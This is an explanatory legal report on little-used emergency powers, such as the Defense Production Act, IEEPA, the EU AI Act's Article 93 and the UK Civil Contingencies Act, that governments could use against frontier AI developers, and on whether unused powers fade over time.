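# Unused emergency powers over private technology firms, and whether governments use them in a crisis

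## What a reserve power is and how disuse is measured

A reserve power is a legal power that a government holds for exceptional cases and seldom or never uses. Many reserve powers apply to private companies, letting a government put its own orders ahead of those of a factory's other customers, take over a telephone network, freeze a bank's transactions or shut down a transmitter. In early 2019 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted at least 178 countries whose constitutions provided for some form of emergency rule. The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so most American ones come from statutes. In 2026 such powers became a practical concern for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

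Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 is a clear example of a reserve power. It lets the president shut down or take over radio stations and, after proclaiming a threat of war, wire networks too.

A standby statute grants powers that can be used only when a stated condition holds, usually a declared emergency. For example, the US Secretary of the Interior may close Fort McHenry, a historic fort in Baltimore, and let the military use it, but only "in case of a national emergency". Some reserve powers have no such condition. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, as one that the president can use at any time.

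Activation is the formal use of a reserve power through an order that binds a firm. For example, President Franklin Roosevelt activated a reserve power in March 1933 when he closed the country's banks by proclamation two days after taking office. A threat to close them would not have counted as activation, and neither does declaring an emergency, which only makes powers available.

A convention is an unwritten rule about how officials use a legal power. Officials treat it as binding, though courts usually do not enforce it. For example, the British monarch may legally refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and politicians of every party would treat a refusal now as a breach of the constitution.

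### Why legislatures grant powers they expect to be rarely used

The usual reason for reserve powers is speed. Elizabeth Goitein notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that a two-chamber deliberative body cannot always act as fast as a crisis demands. When Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, he relied on a First World War trading law, though it was doubtful that the law applied. Congress passed a proper statute three days later, which is very quick for a legislature but still slow during a bank run.

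Legislatures also want to prepare for events that nobody has foreseen. Existing powers may not cover such an event, so drafters write new ones broadly and leave the judgment to whoever is in office. A broad power will also cover cases its drafters never had in mind. For example, a 1956 provision lets the government call military reservists to active duty in a national emergency. In March 1970 President Richard Nixon declared an emergency over a postal strike and used reservists to move the mail.

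A third motive, bargaining power over firms that the state depends on, is harder to document, though the terms of some powers suggest it. The outer Continental Shelf is the federal seabed where companies drill for oil and gas. Since 1953, every lease there has had to let the Secretary of the Interior suspend the company's operations, with compensation, during a war or national emergency if the Secretary of Defense recommends it. The Brennan Center found no use of this right. It may still give the government leverage, because a company that knows it can be ordered to stop operating has less room to hold out in a dispute. It is unclear whether Congress intended this in 1953.

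### The National Emergencies Act of 1976

President Woodrow Wilson issued the first proclamation of national emergency in February 1917. For the next six decades, a president could make every standby statute available with a single proclamation, and nothing required the emergency to end. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study what would happen if Congress terminated the emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. It found that four emergencies were in force, the oldest declared by President Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, and that some 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651). The Act made the powers activated by the old emergencies dormant again and set up a procedure for declaring new emergencies.

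The president starts the procedure by declaring a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president largely decides when to declare one.

Before using a standby power, the president must both declare an emergency and name the provision of law that contains the power, either in the declaration or in a later published order. The naming requirement is the main change from the older practice. It also helps in counting how often powers are used, since each use under the Act should have a citation.

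The president must also send Congress all significant orders, confidentially where appropriate, and a report on emergency spending for every six-month period. At a 2023 hearing, subcommittee chairman Scott Perry said it was unclear whether anyone was producing or receiving the spending reports (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Never-Ending Emergencies*, 2023).

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents routinely renew them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The first, which blocked Iranian government property in November 1979, was still in force after a renewal in November 2025. The list also includes the 2019 emergency over the supply chain for information and communications technology,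 which bears directly on technology firms and which the president renewed in May 2026.

An emergency can also end early, by a presidential proclamation or by a joint resolution of Congress. Under the Act's fast-track procedure, such a resolution gets 15 calendar days in committee, then a floor vote within three days. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should continue, but this review rarely happens. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that one Senate committee carried it out in 1980, for the Iran emergency, but found no public sign of another such meeting for about 25 years afterward.

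The larger obstacle to ending an emergency is the president's veto. Under the original Act, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, and in 1985 Congress substituted the joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of either one.

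By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. President Joe Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency. Congress voted twice to end President Donald Trump's 2019 emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed both resolutions, as the watchdog group POGO recounts in *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. In February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but AP (2026) called the vote largely symbolic because Trump could veto the resolution. Even a successful resolution would not cancel penalties a company incurred during the emergency.

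### The Brennan Center's count

The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, revised several times since) is the fullest inventory of American standby powers. It now lists 150, of which 137 may become available when the president declares a national emergency and 13 require a declaration by Congress. Some are trivial, such as letting members of the Coast Guard act as notaries. Others are very strong, such as the communications powers already mentioned and the power to freeze any asset in which a foreigner has an interest, even if an American owns it.

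Few of these powers are difficult to invoke. The September 2019 edition covered 136 powers, of which 96 required only that the president sign a declaration. Another 12 carried a token condition, such as a certificate from an agency head, and 15 had a more substantial one. Only Congress could activate the remaining 13.

The researchers built on earlier lists and recorded each power's subject, the wording of its trigger and every use they could find. To find uses, they relied on Westlaw, a commercial legal database that shows which later documents cite a given section of law. If those documents showed no use, they marked the power as having no relevant citations. They set apart orders in which a president had delegated a power to an official without exercising it.

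The Brennan Center's best-known finding is that 67 percent of the powers appear never to have been invoked, but its own pages differ on which laws that percentage covers. *President Has Extraordinary Authority Under Emergency Declarations That Have Gone Unchecked* (2018), its press release, mentions 58 laws more than 50 years old and then refers to "67 percent of them", which reads as a claim about those older laws. The guide and the center's online summary both apply the figure to "the laws in the database". The guide's wording should take precedence because the guide is the study itself. On that reading, about 91 of 136 powers had no known use, not 39 of 58.

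The number is also seven years old. Presidents have declared 29 more emergencies since that edition, including the one for COVID-19, and some of the 91 powers may have been used for the first time, so the percentage may not hold for today's 150 powers. In the 2019 data, six other powers had each been used more than ten times. The most used by far was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions.

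### Why disuse is hard to measure

"Never invoked" here means that researchers found no invocation in one database, and the guide includes at least one power that was used even though the search found no record of it. A 1977 provision of clean-air law lets a governor ask the president to find a regional or national energy emergency, which allows a temporary suspension of some pollution rules. The entry is marked as having no relevant citations, but the researchers note directly beneath it that the provision supported regional emergencies in eight states in the late 1970s, though never a national one.

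Secrecy is a more serious problem. Section 94 of the UK's Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister direct telecommunications companies in the interests of national security, and the companies could not reveal the directions if the minister objected. In November 2015 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, disclosed that the security agencies had used section 94 for years to obtain communications records in bulk. Until then, anyone relying on the public record would have wrongly classed the power as dormant.

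The use of a similar British power became public in 2025 only through a leak. In February, *The Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had served Apple with a notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, demanding access to encrypted cloud backups. The law forbids companies to disclose such notices, and the government would not confirm that this one existed. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, but outsiders could directly observe little else. In October, the press reported a second notice, limited to British users' data. When a power can be used in secret like this, the absence of public records is very weak evidence that it has not been used.

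Counting by statute can also make a power look more used than it is, because one statute may grant several powers. Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in nearly every declared emergency since 1979, almost always for sanctions. Goitein notes that none had used it for tariffs until 2025, and she argues that the law does not permit them. Even a long list of invocations would have given no warning of the tariffs. The unused powers in a statute are often the ones a company most needs to know about.

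Some powers go unused because officials get the same result in another way. During the Second World War, the Coast Guard trained at Fort McHenry, part of which the War Department had leased from the park service. The lease was a substitute power, meaning another legal or commercial tool that gets a government the same result at lower cost. A researcher who saw only the unused statute might wrongly conclude that the government did not want the fort.

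The results also depend on what is searched. The Brennan Center left out agency regulations, presidential directives and crisis laws that do not use the word "emergency". A Lawfare analysis comparing presidents' emergency orders included only orders and proclamations containing that word, so its totals were probably too low.

A company may face an "unused" power that has never been used, is seldom used, or has only been threatened. A power is never used if no official has issued an order under it, openly or in secret. It is seldom used if orders exist but are rare, as with the right to take back surplus military airfields from local governments, which the government exercised at least once during the Korean War. A power that officials have only threatened to use is harder to classify, because the threat may have changed what somebody did without leaving an order to record in a database. Officials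 may also threaten actions that the law doesn't provide for. Goitein reports that in 2025 Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., although none of the 137 powers covers that force.

Scholars and officials may agree that a power has gone unused but disagree about what will happen to it. One view is that unused powers fade, because each year of restraint makes a first use harder to justify. Another is that they work as threats, and that firms comply often enough that governments do not need to issue orders. A third is that they stay unused until a crisis, when officials use them, often for purposes that lawmakers did not foresee.

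## The little-used powers that already reach AI developers

Governments already have several reserve powers over frontier AI developers. The main American ones come from the Defense Production Act, section 706 of the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The European Commission has powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

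Of these laws, only the AI Act expressly contains a stop power, a legal power to halt the training, release or running of an AI system. That power mainly concerns release. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase companies' production, so using it to halt something would require a somewhat creative reading of the law.

### Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

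Congress passed the Defense Production Act to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president require any capable firm to accept a government contract and, through a priority order, to serve that contract before its other customers. A separate allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the national defense requires. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a model from a developer but could not conscript its researchers.

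A priority order might require an AI developer to give the Pentagon access to an existing model ahead of other customers. An allocation order might reserve part of the company's data-center capacity for defense work.

The president can issue an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) without a declared emergency and only has to consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The definition of national defense also covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has widened it over the years, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The test is stricter for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must then find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense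 needs without significantly disrupting civilian supply.

The president rarely decides individual cases. A 2012 executive order delegated most of the work to cabinet departments, and the Commerce Department covers whatever the others do not, which probably includes AI models. The Pentagon places its priority orders under Commerce's rules.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies two grounds on which those rules let companies refuse orders. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It is less clear whether the government can force a company to make a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court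 of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. A developer would therefore have a stronger case for refusing to train a new model to order than for refusing to hand over an existing one.

The government cannot use Title I, as printed in the U.S. Code, to force a private person to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level official the president has designated, authorizes it. Title I has no comparable exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

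The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but individuals can be imprisoned, and the government can also ask a federal district court for an injunction. A company fighting an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Rozenshtein credits this approach to the lawyer Charlie Bullock.

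Agencies regularly use priority orders under Title I, including for software, so these are hardly a reserve power. The government used the other half of Title I, allocation, to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but according to Baker it has barely used the power since. Rozenshtein describes the broader Title I powers as largely untested, despite some use to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. These powers became relevant to AI in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against the developer Anthropic.

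### Information demands and the 2023 reporting rule

Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president decides what is necessary or appropriate, but the demand must help administer or enforce the Act. The section also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey particular industries. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a district court to enforce it. The maximum penalty is the same as under Title I.

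On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to obtain safety information from AI developers. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain large models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report on:

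- their training activities and how they protected them from physical and cyber threats
- who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior

Companies and others with very large computing clusters also had to report them. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

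Critics objected that the Act concerns supply. Section 705 is a tool for administering the rest of the statute, and they argued that the government does not need a model's safety results to place orders or expand production. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the reporting requirements "overreach". The order's drafters seem to have expected the objection, because they described the purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. That argument is reasonable for models the government relies on or might need in a war, but weaker for a model with no likely defense use. A court might have accepted it even then, because the definition of national defense is broad.

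No court settled the question, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The statute did not change, so a later president could issue a similar demand. Rozenshtein argues that the episode makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all.

Section 705 would not have let Biden block a model's release, however bad its test results. His order required companies to give the government information but left decisions about the model to the companies.

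### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to coordinate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president, or an official with delegated authority, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies face no penalty for staying out, and those that take part have a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims for what they do under the agreement.

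The government used section 708 of the Defense Production Act for medical supplies during the pandemic. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that Trump used it in June 2026, after nine months of preparation, to let munitions makers work together.

A section 708 agreement may be the closest thing in the Act to a lawful route for a joint pause. Developers that agreed to delay training more powerful models could face an antitrust suit, and a section 708 agreement might protect them. The government would have to argue that the delay helped provide for the national defense, and the agreement would bind only companies that chose to join it.

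### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

Congress moved the Act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law. The extension is in section 2004, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1. Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). As of December 5, the Act has six days left.

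Short extensions like this are common. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush responded with an order that substituted similar priority powers from older laws, including the Selective Service Act.

The Defense Production Act's other lapse began on September 30, 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's alert to contractors, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, called it a significant event for the defense industry. Congress revived the Act that November until January 30, 2026, and in December extended it to September 30, 2026.

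Another extension looks likely but not certain. In early December, negotiators were discussing a spending package that would run into late March, as Bloomberg reported in *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran*. The package might also include the annual defense policy bill. The House version of that bill would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A spending package would extend the Act only if Congress included a provision like section 2004.

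If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would lose its priority and allocation powers but keep some others. Section 708, which provides for voluntary agreements, never expires (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The text of section 705 also lets the president demand information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, though a company might dispute how that fits with the expiry clause.

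Congress is also considering tighter limits on those powers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would make Title I a standby statute, but it might not protect AI developers much because presidents can declare emergencies so freely.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

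Section 706 lets the president close or take over radio stations in more circumstances than it does wire facilities. For radio stations, the president need only proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. For wire facilities, which would include the cables that carry internet traffic, the proclamation must concern a state or threat of war involving the United States. Control over wire facilities must end no later than six months after that war or threat ends.

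The president decides in both cases. The owner is entitled to just compensation, and an owner who rejects the government's figure can take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest. The section has no special procedure for contesting the closure itself, so an owner would have to use the ordinary federal courts. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined only $5,000, but individuals can go to prison for a year, or for up to 20 years if they intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

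Presidents relied on the section mainly during the Second World War, and no known order under it has bound an AI developer. It is unclear whether one could. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, and the government might argue that this covers a data center. The developer would reply that a data center mainly computes, and that Congress was regulating telephone and telegraph companies.

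### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Treasury usually administers the resulting sanctions, and Commerce handles some technology rules.

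The penalties are much heavier than those under the other American statutes. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction.

The government routinely uses the Act for sanctions, but in June 2024 Commerce also used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The government could probably ban the sale of a Chinese AI model in the same way.

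Using the Act against an American developer would be harder, because it would need both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Both requirements offer less protection than they seem to. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, while investigating it. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the government's reading of the Act, holding that a foreign interest could include a beneficial interest, even though an American corporation held legal title. Leading AI developers have foreign customers, and some have foreign investors, so the government could argue that a foreign interest exists. It would still have to explain why the danger came from abroad, which would be easier if a foreign state had stolen a model's weights than if a model had proved dangerous in a test.

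The Act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and most informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied on those exemptions when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI developer might argue that a chatbot's answers qualify too, though it is unclear how a court would rule. Companies can challenge orders in federal court, and judges have recently enforced limits on the Act. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026. Rozenshtein links that ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which courts distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous text.

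### Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. These powers don't require a declared emergency, and they work in steps.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help.

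Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is a stronger measure, although EU law would still require it to be proportionate.

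A provider that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 150,000 times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change the fine, but filing a case does not automatically suspend the decision.

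The law does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Some duties begin earlier, such as notifying the Commission when the provider knows that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. But Article 93 seems a poor basis for halting a training run or shutting down a model that a company uses only in its own research. It also gives the Commission no direct authority over a model's use outside the EU.

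The Commission had not publicly ordered any restriction, withdrawal or recall by early December 2026, though the press reported that it planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Part 2 of the UK Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make new law quickly in an emergency. It applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, energy or communications, so a major AI-enabled cyberattack could qualify. The government can use this power only if the emergency has begun or is about to begin, the new law is needed urgently, and existing law would be too slow or too weak.

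The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can provide for requisitioning or destroying property and can prohibit specified activities. These powers are wide enough to cover ordering a data center to shut down or banning use of a particular model. The regulations could also compel a company to supply something.

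The Act has stricter time limits than most American emergency laws. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can quash them, including for breaching human rights law. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months.

No government has ever used Part 2. During the pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and the new Coronavirus Act 2020. Applied to AI, British regulations could shut a data center in Britain or block British access to a model, but they could not directly stop a company from training one in Texas.

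### Whether the American powers could halt a model

The allocation power in Title I is probably the strongest American candidate for a stop power. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of particular materials, services or facilities. In October 1950, the Truman administration similarly banned new construction of amusement venues such as bowling alleys and racetracks to save building materials. By the same logic, Commerce could forbid a developer from using scarce AI chips for a large civilian training run if the military needed them.

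A dangerous model is not a shortage, so it is hard to fit under Commerce's regulations, which reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot secure enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption. The government could rewrite those regulations. It could also argue that stopping a model capable of attacking power grids protects critical infrastructure, which the Act counts as national defense. The Act's wording is broad enough to make this a serious argument. But Rozenshtein notes that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and a ban on training is far from that. A court would probably be more receptive to a temporary diversion of chips than to an indefinite ban on building a model.

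Priority orders could slow a developer by filling its data centers with government work, but the government would have to place genuine defense orders and pay for them.

The government could use Section 706 to cut a model off from its users during a war or threat of war. The power would be less effective at stopping training, because a training run inside a single data center can continue without an outside connection. To close the data center, the government would have to make the doubtful argument that it is a wire communication facility. The government could also stop training indirectly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, by freezing the money a developer uses to pay for electricity and computing, but only if it could show the required foreign connection. A supply-chain risk designation would not stop training or shut down a model, because it only excludes a supplier's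 products from certain federal purchases.

An American president who wanted to stop a domestic model would therefore have a plausible legal argument but no clear authority. The argument might be enough for a few days, since a developer would probably obey first and sue afterward. It would be much less reliable for a halt lasting months.

| Power | Trigger | What it can get from an AI developer | Maximum penalty | Record of use |
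|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | President considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Supply | $10,000 and one year in prison | Routine |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | Same, with extra findings for control of a civilian market | Supply; possibly a halt, if framed as saving scarce resources | $10,000 and one year in prison | Rare since the Korean War |
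| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Needed to administer or enforce the Act | Information only | $10,000 and one year in prison | Industry surveys; AI reports under the 2023 order |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Possible direct threat to national defense | Voluntary cooperation, perhaps including a joint pause | None for declining | Occasional, most recently for munitions in 2026 |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war, for wire facilities | A halt to network access; training is doubtful | $5,000 for companies; normally one year in prison for individuals | Mainly the Second World War |
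| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | A halt to transactions with a foreign interest | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Constant for sanctions; rare against domestic organizations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk | Information and access for testing | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
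| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | A halt to availability in the EU | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Serious and urgent emergency that existing law cannot handle | Supply or a halt, within the UK | Three months in prison and a fine | Never used |

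## The view that unused powers fade

A law normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, no matter how long it goes unused. People who think unused powers fade accept this, but they argue that in practice, after enough years, officials will no longer be willing or able to use the power, and a company can plan as if it did not exist.

### How a power could become unusable

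A power could fade because a convention forms against using it. One official declines to use the power, later officials do the same, and eventually they treat restraint as a rule. This happened with the British monarch's power to refuse assent to bills.

Governments can also lose the staff, plans and knowledge that a power requires. To ration metals during the Korean War, the Truman administration created the National Production Authority in the Commerce Department. The agency divided steel, copper and aluminum among users every quarter, which required knowing how much each user needed. It had this system running within a year, partly because it could copy one from the Second World War and because people who had run the earlier system were still available. Commerce abolished the agency in 1953. An official who wanted to ration AI chips today would have similar legal authority but none of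 that staff or experience.

This obstacle is serious for a large program but much less so for a narrow order. In April 2020, only weeks into the pandemic emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the same allocation power to restrict exports of certain masks and gloves.

The last mechanism is political backlash. The longer a power goes unused, the more reason companies and investors have to plan on it staying unused. The first official to use it upsets those plans and has no precedent to cite in defense. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody observes the backlash to a power that officials decided not to use.

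The distinction between these mechanisms matters because they fail under different conditions. An official can break a convention in an afternoon, but even a determined government needs months to rebuild lost capacity.

### Jennings's test and the Canadian power of disallowance

Disuse does not by itself create a convention. In the 1930s, the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed deciding whether a convention exists by asking what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought that a single precedent with a good reason might be enough, but that a long series without a reason would not be, unless the people involved clearly regarded themselves as bound.

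Canada's power of disallowance is probably the best case for the view that powers fade. The Constitution Act of 1867 lets the federal cabinet annul any provincial law within a year of receiving it, for any reason. Federal governments did this 112 times, sometimes to protect private companies. In the 1880s they repeatedly annulled Manitoba's railway charters, which threatened the Canadian Pacific Railway's monopoly, and in 1937 they annulled Alberta laws aimed at the banks. They last used the power in 1943, against an Alberta law that barred land sales to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a Christian communal group.

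The precedents for restraint now cover more than 80 years. Most provincial laws give the federal government no reason to intervene, so the useful precedents are those where it had a reason and still held back. In 1977 Quebec passed a language law that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government strongly disliked, but Trudeau declined to disallow it. A related power, reservation, lets a province's lieutenant governor send a bill to the federal cabinet instead of approving it. Saskatchewan's lieutenant governor did this in 1961 with a bill on mining contracts, and the cabinet approved it, though it probably disagreed with the contents.

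It is less clear that federal politicians believe they are bound. Pierre Trudeau may have left a Quebec law in place simply because he thought annulling it would help the separatists who had just won office there. In late 2022, when Alberta was preparing a law to resist federal measures it considered unconstitutional, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said he was not looking for a fight but would not take anything off the table. If he had felt bound by a rule, he could have said so.

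The rule is well justified because provincial legislatures answer to their own voters, and courts can strike down provincial laws that go too far. The federal government can therefore use litigation instead of disallowance, which is politically easier. But litigation doesn't always work, because the constitution lets provinces shield laws from some rights claims. Quebec did so in 2019 with a law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. A few critics urged the federal government to bring back disallowance in response, but it did not.

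A convention against disallowance probably exists, but the weakest part of the case is whether politicians believe they are bound by it. The Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019) uses a looser test, which requires only that politicians "ought to consider themselves bound". The convention passes that test more easily, but a rule that the federal cabinet merely ought to accept gives little protection to a province that relies on it. Canadian governments also agreed to remove the power from the constitution in the Charlottetown Accord of 1992, which voters rejected. Politicians who were certain that the power could no longer be used would have had little need to repeal it, although the governments may only have been removing a provision they considered obsolete.

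### Albert's account of constitutional desuetude

Desuetude is the idea that a law loses its force through long disuse. Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, developed a version of it for constitutions in 2014, with Canadian disallowance as a leading example. He argues that a constitutional provision stops binding political actors when they knowingly leave it unused for a long time and also publicly repudiate it. Albert thinks this harms the rule of law because the text stays the same, so people can no longer learn from the constitution what their government may do.

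Albert's standard is difficult to meet because desuetude, unlike ordinary disuse, requires repudiation. Officials who have never needed a power, or have forgotten they have it, have not repudiated it.

Most reserve powers over private companies would fail this standard. They usually come from ordinary statutes, which Albert's account was not designed to cover, and legislatures often renew them rather than repudiate them. Congress has repeatedly reauthorized the Defense Production Act, including its little-used allocation power. The government's right to suspend drilling on offshore leases is more obscure, but officials have not disowned it either. Judges sometimes treat long disuse as evidence of what a statute means, but that is a separate question from whether officials feel bound by the disuse.

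### March-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 is a good test of whether unused powers over private firms fade, because outsiders have repeatedly asked the government to use one of the Act's powers and the government has explained its refusals. The Act lets universities and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. A 1983 presidential memorandum extended the policy to other contractors.

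In return, the agency that paid for the research can "march in" and require the patent holder to license the invention to somebody else on reasonable terms. If the holder refuses, the agency can grant the license itself. The agency must first find that at least one of four grounds applies:

- the holder is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use
- a health or safety need is going unmet
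- the holder is not meeting federal requirements for public use
- the holder or a licensee has broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States

No agency has ever used its march-in rights. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to do so and refused them all, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Most were petitions to the health department for lower prices. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* describes the first six refusals by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the GAO study describes a later one by the health department, which oversees NIH.

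| Decision | Product | Complaint | Main reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | CellPro's bone marrow device | CellPro had infringed the patents and wanted a license | The patent holder and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to sell their own device |
| 2004 | Norvir, an HIV drug | High price | The drug was sufficiently available |
| 2004 | Xalatan, a glaucoma drug | Higher price than abroad | The drug was readily available |
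| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for Fabry disease | Shortage | The maker was fixing the problem, and rivals were unlikely to win approval sooner |
| 2013 | Norvir | Higher price than in other rich countries | A price gap met none of the four grounds |
| 2016 | Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug | Wholesale price of about $129,000 a year | Sales were rising and there was no sign of a shortage |
| 2023 | Xtandi | High price | The drug was widely available, and marching in would take too long to lower the price |

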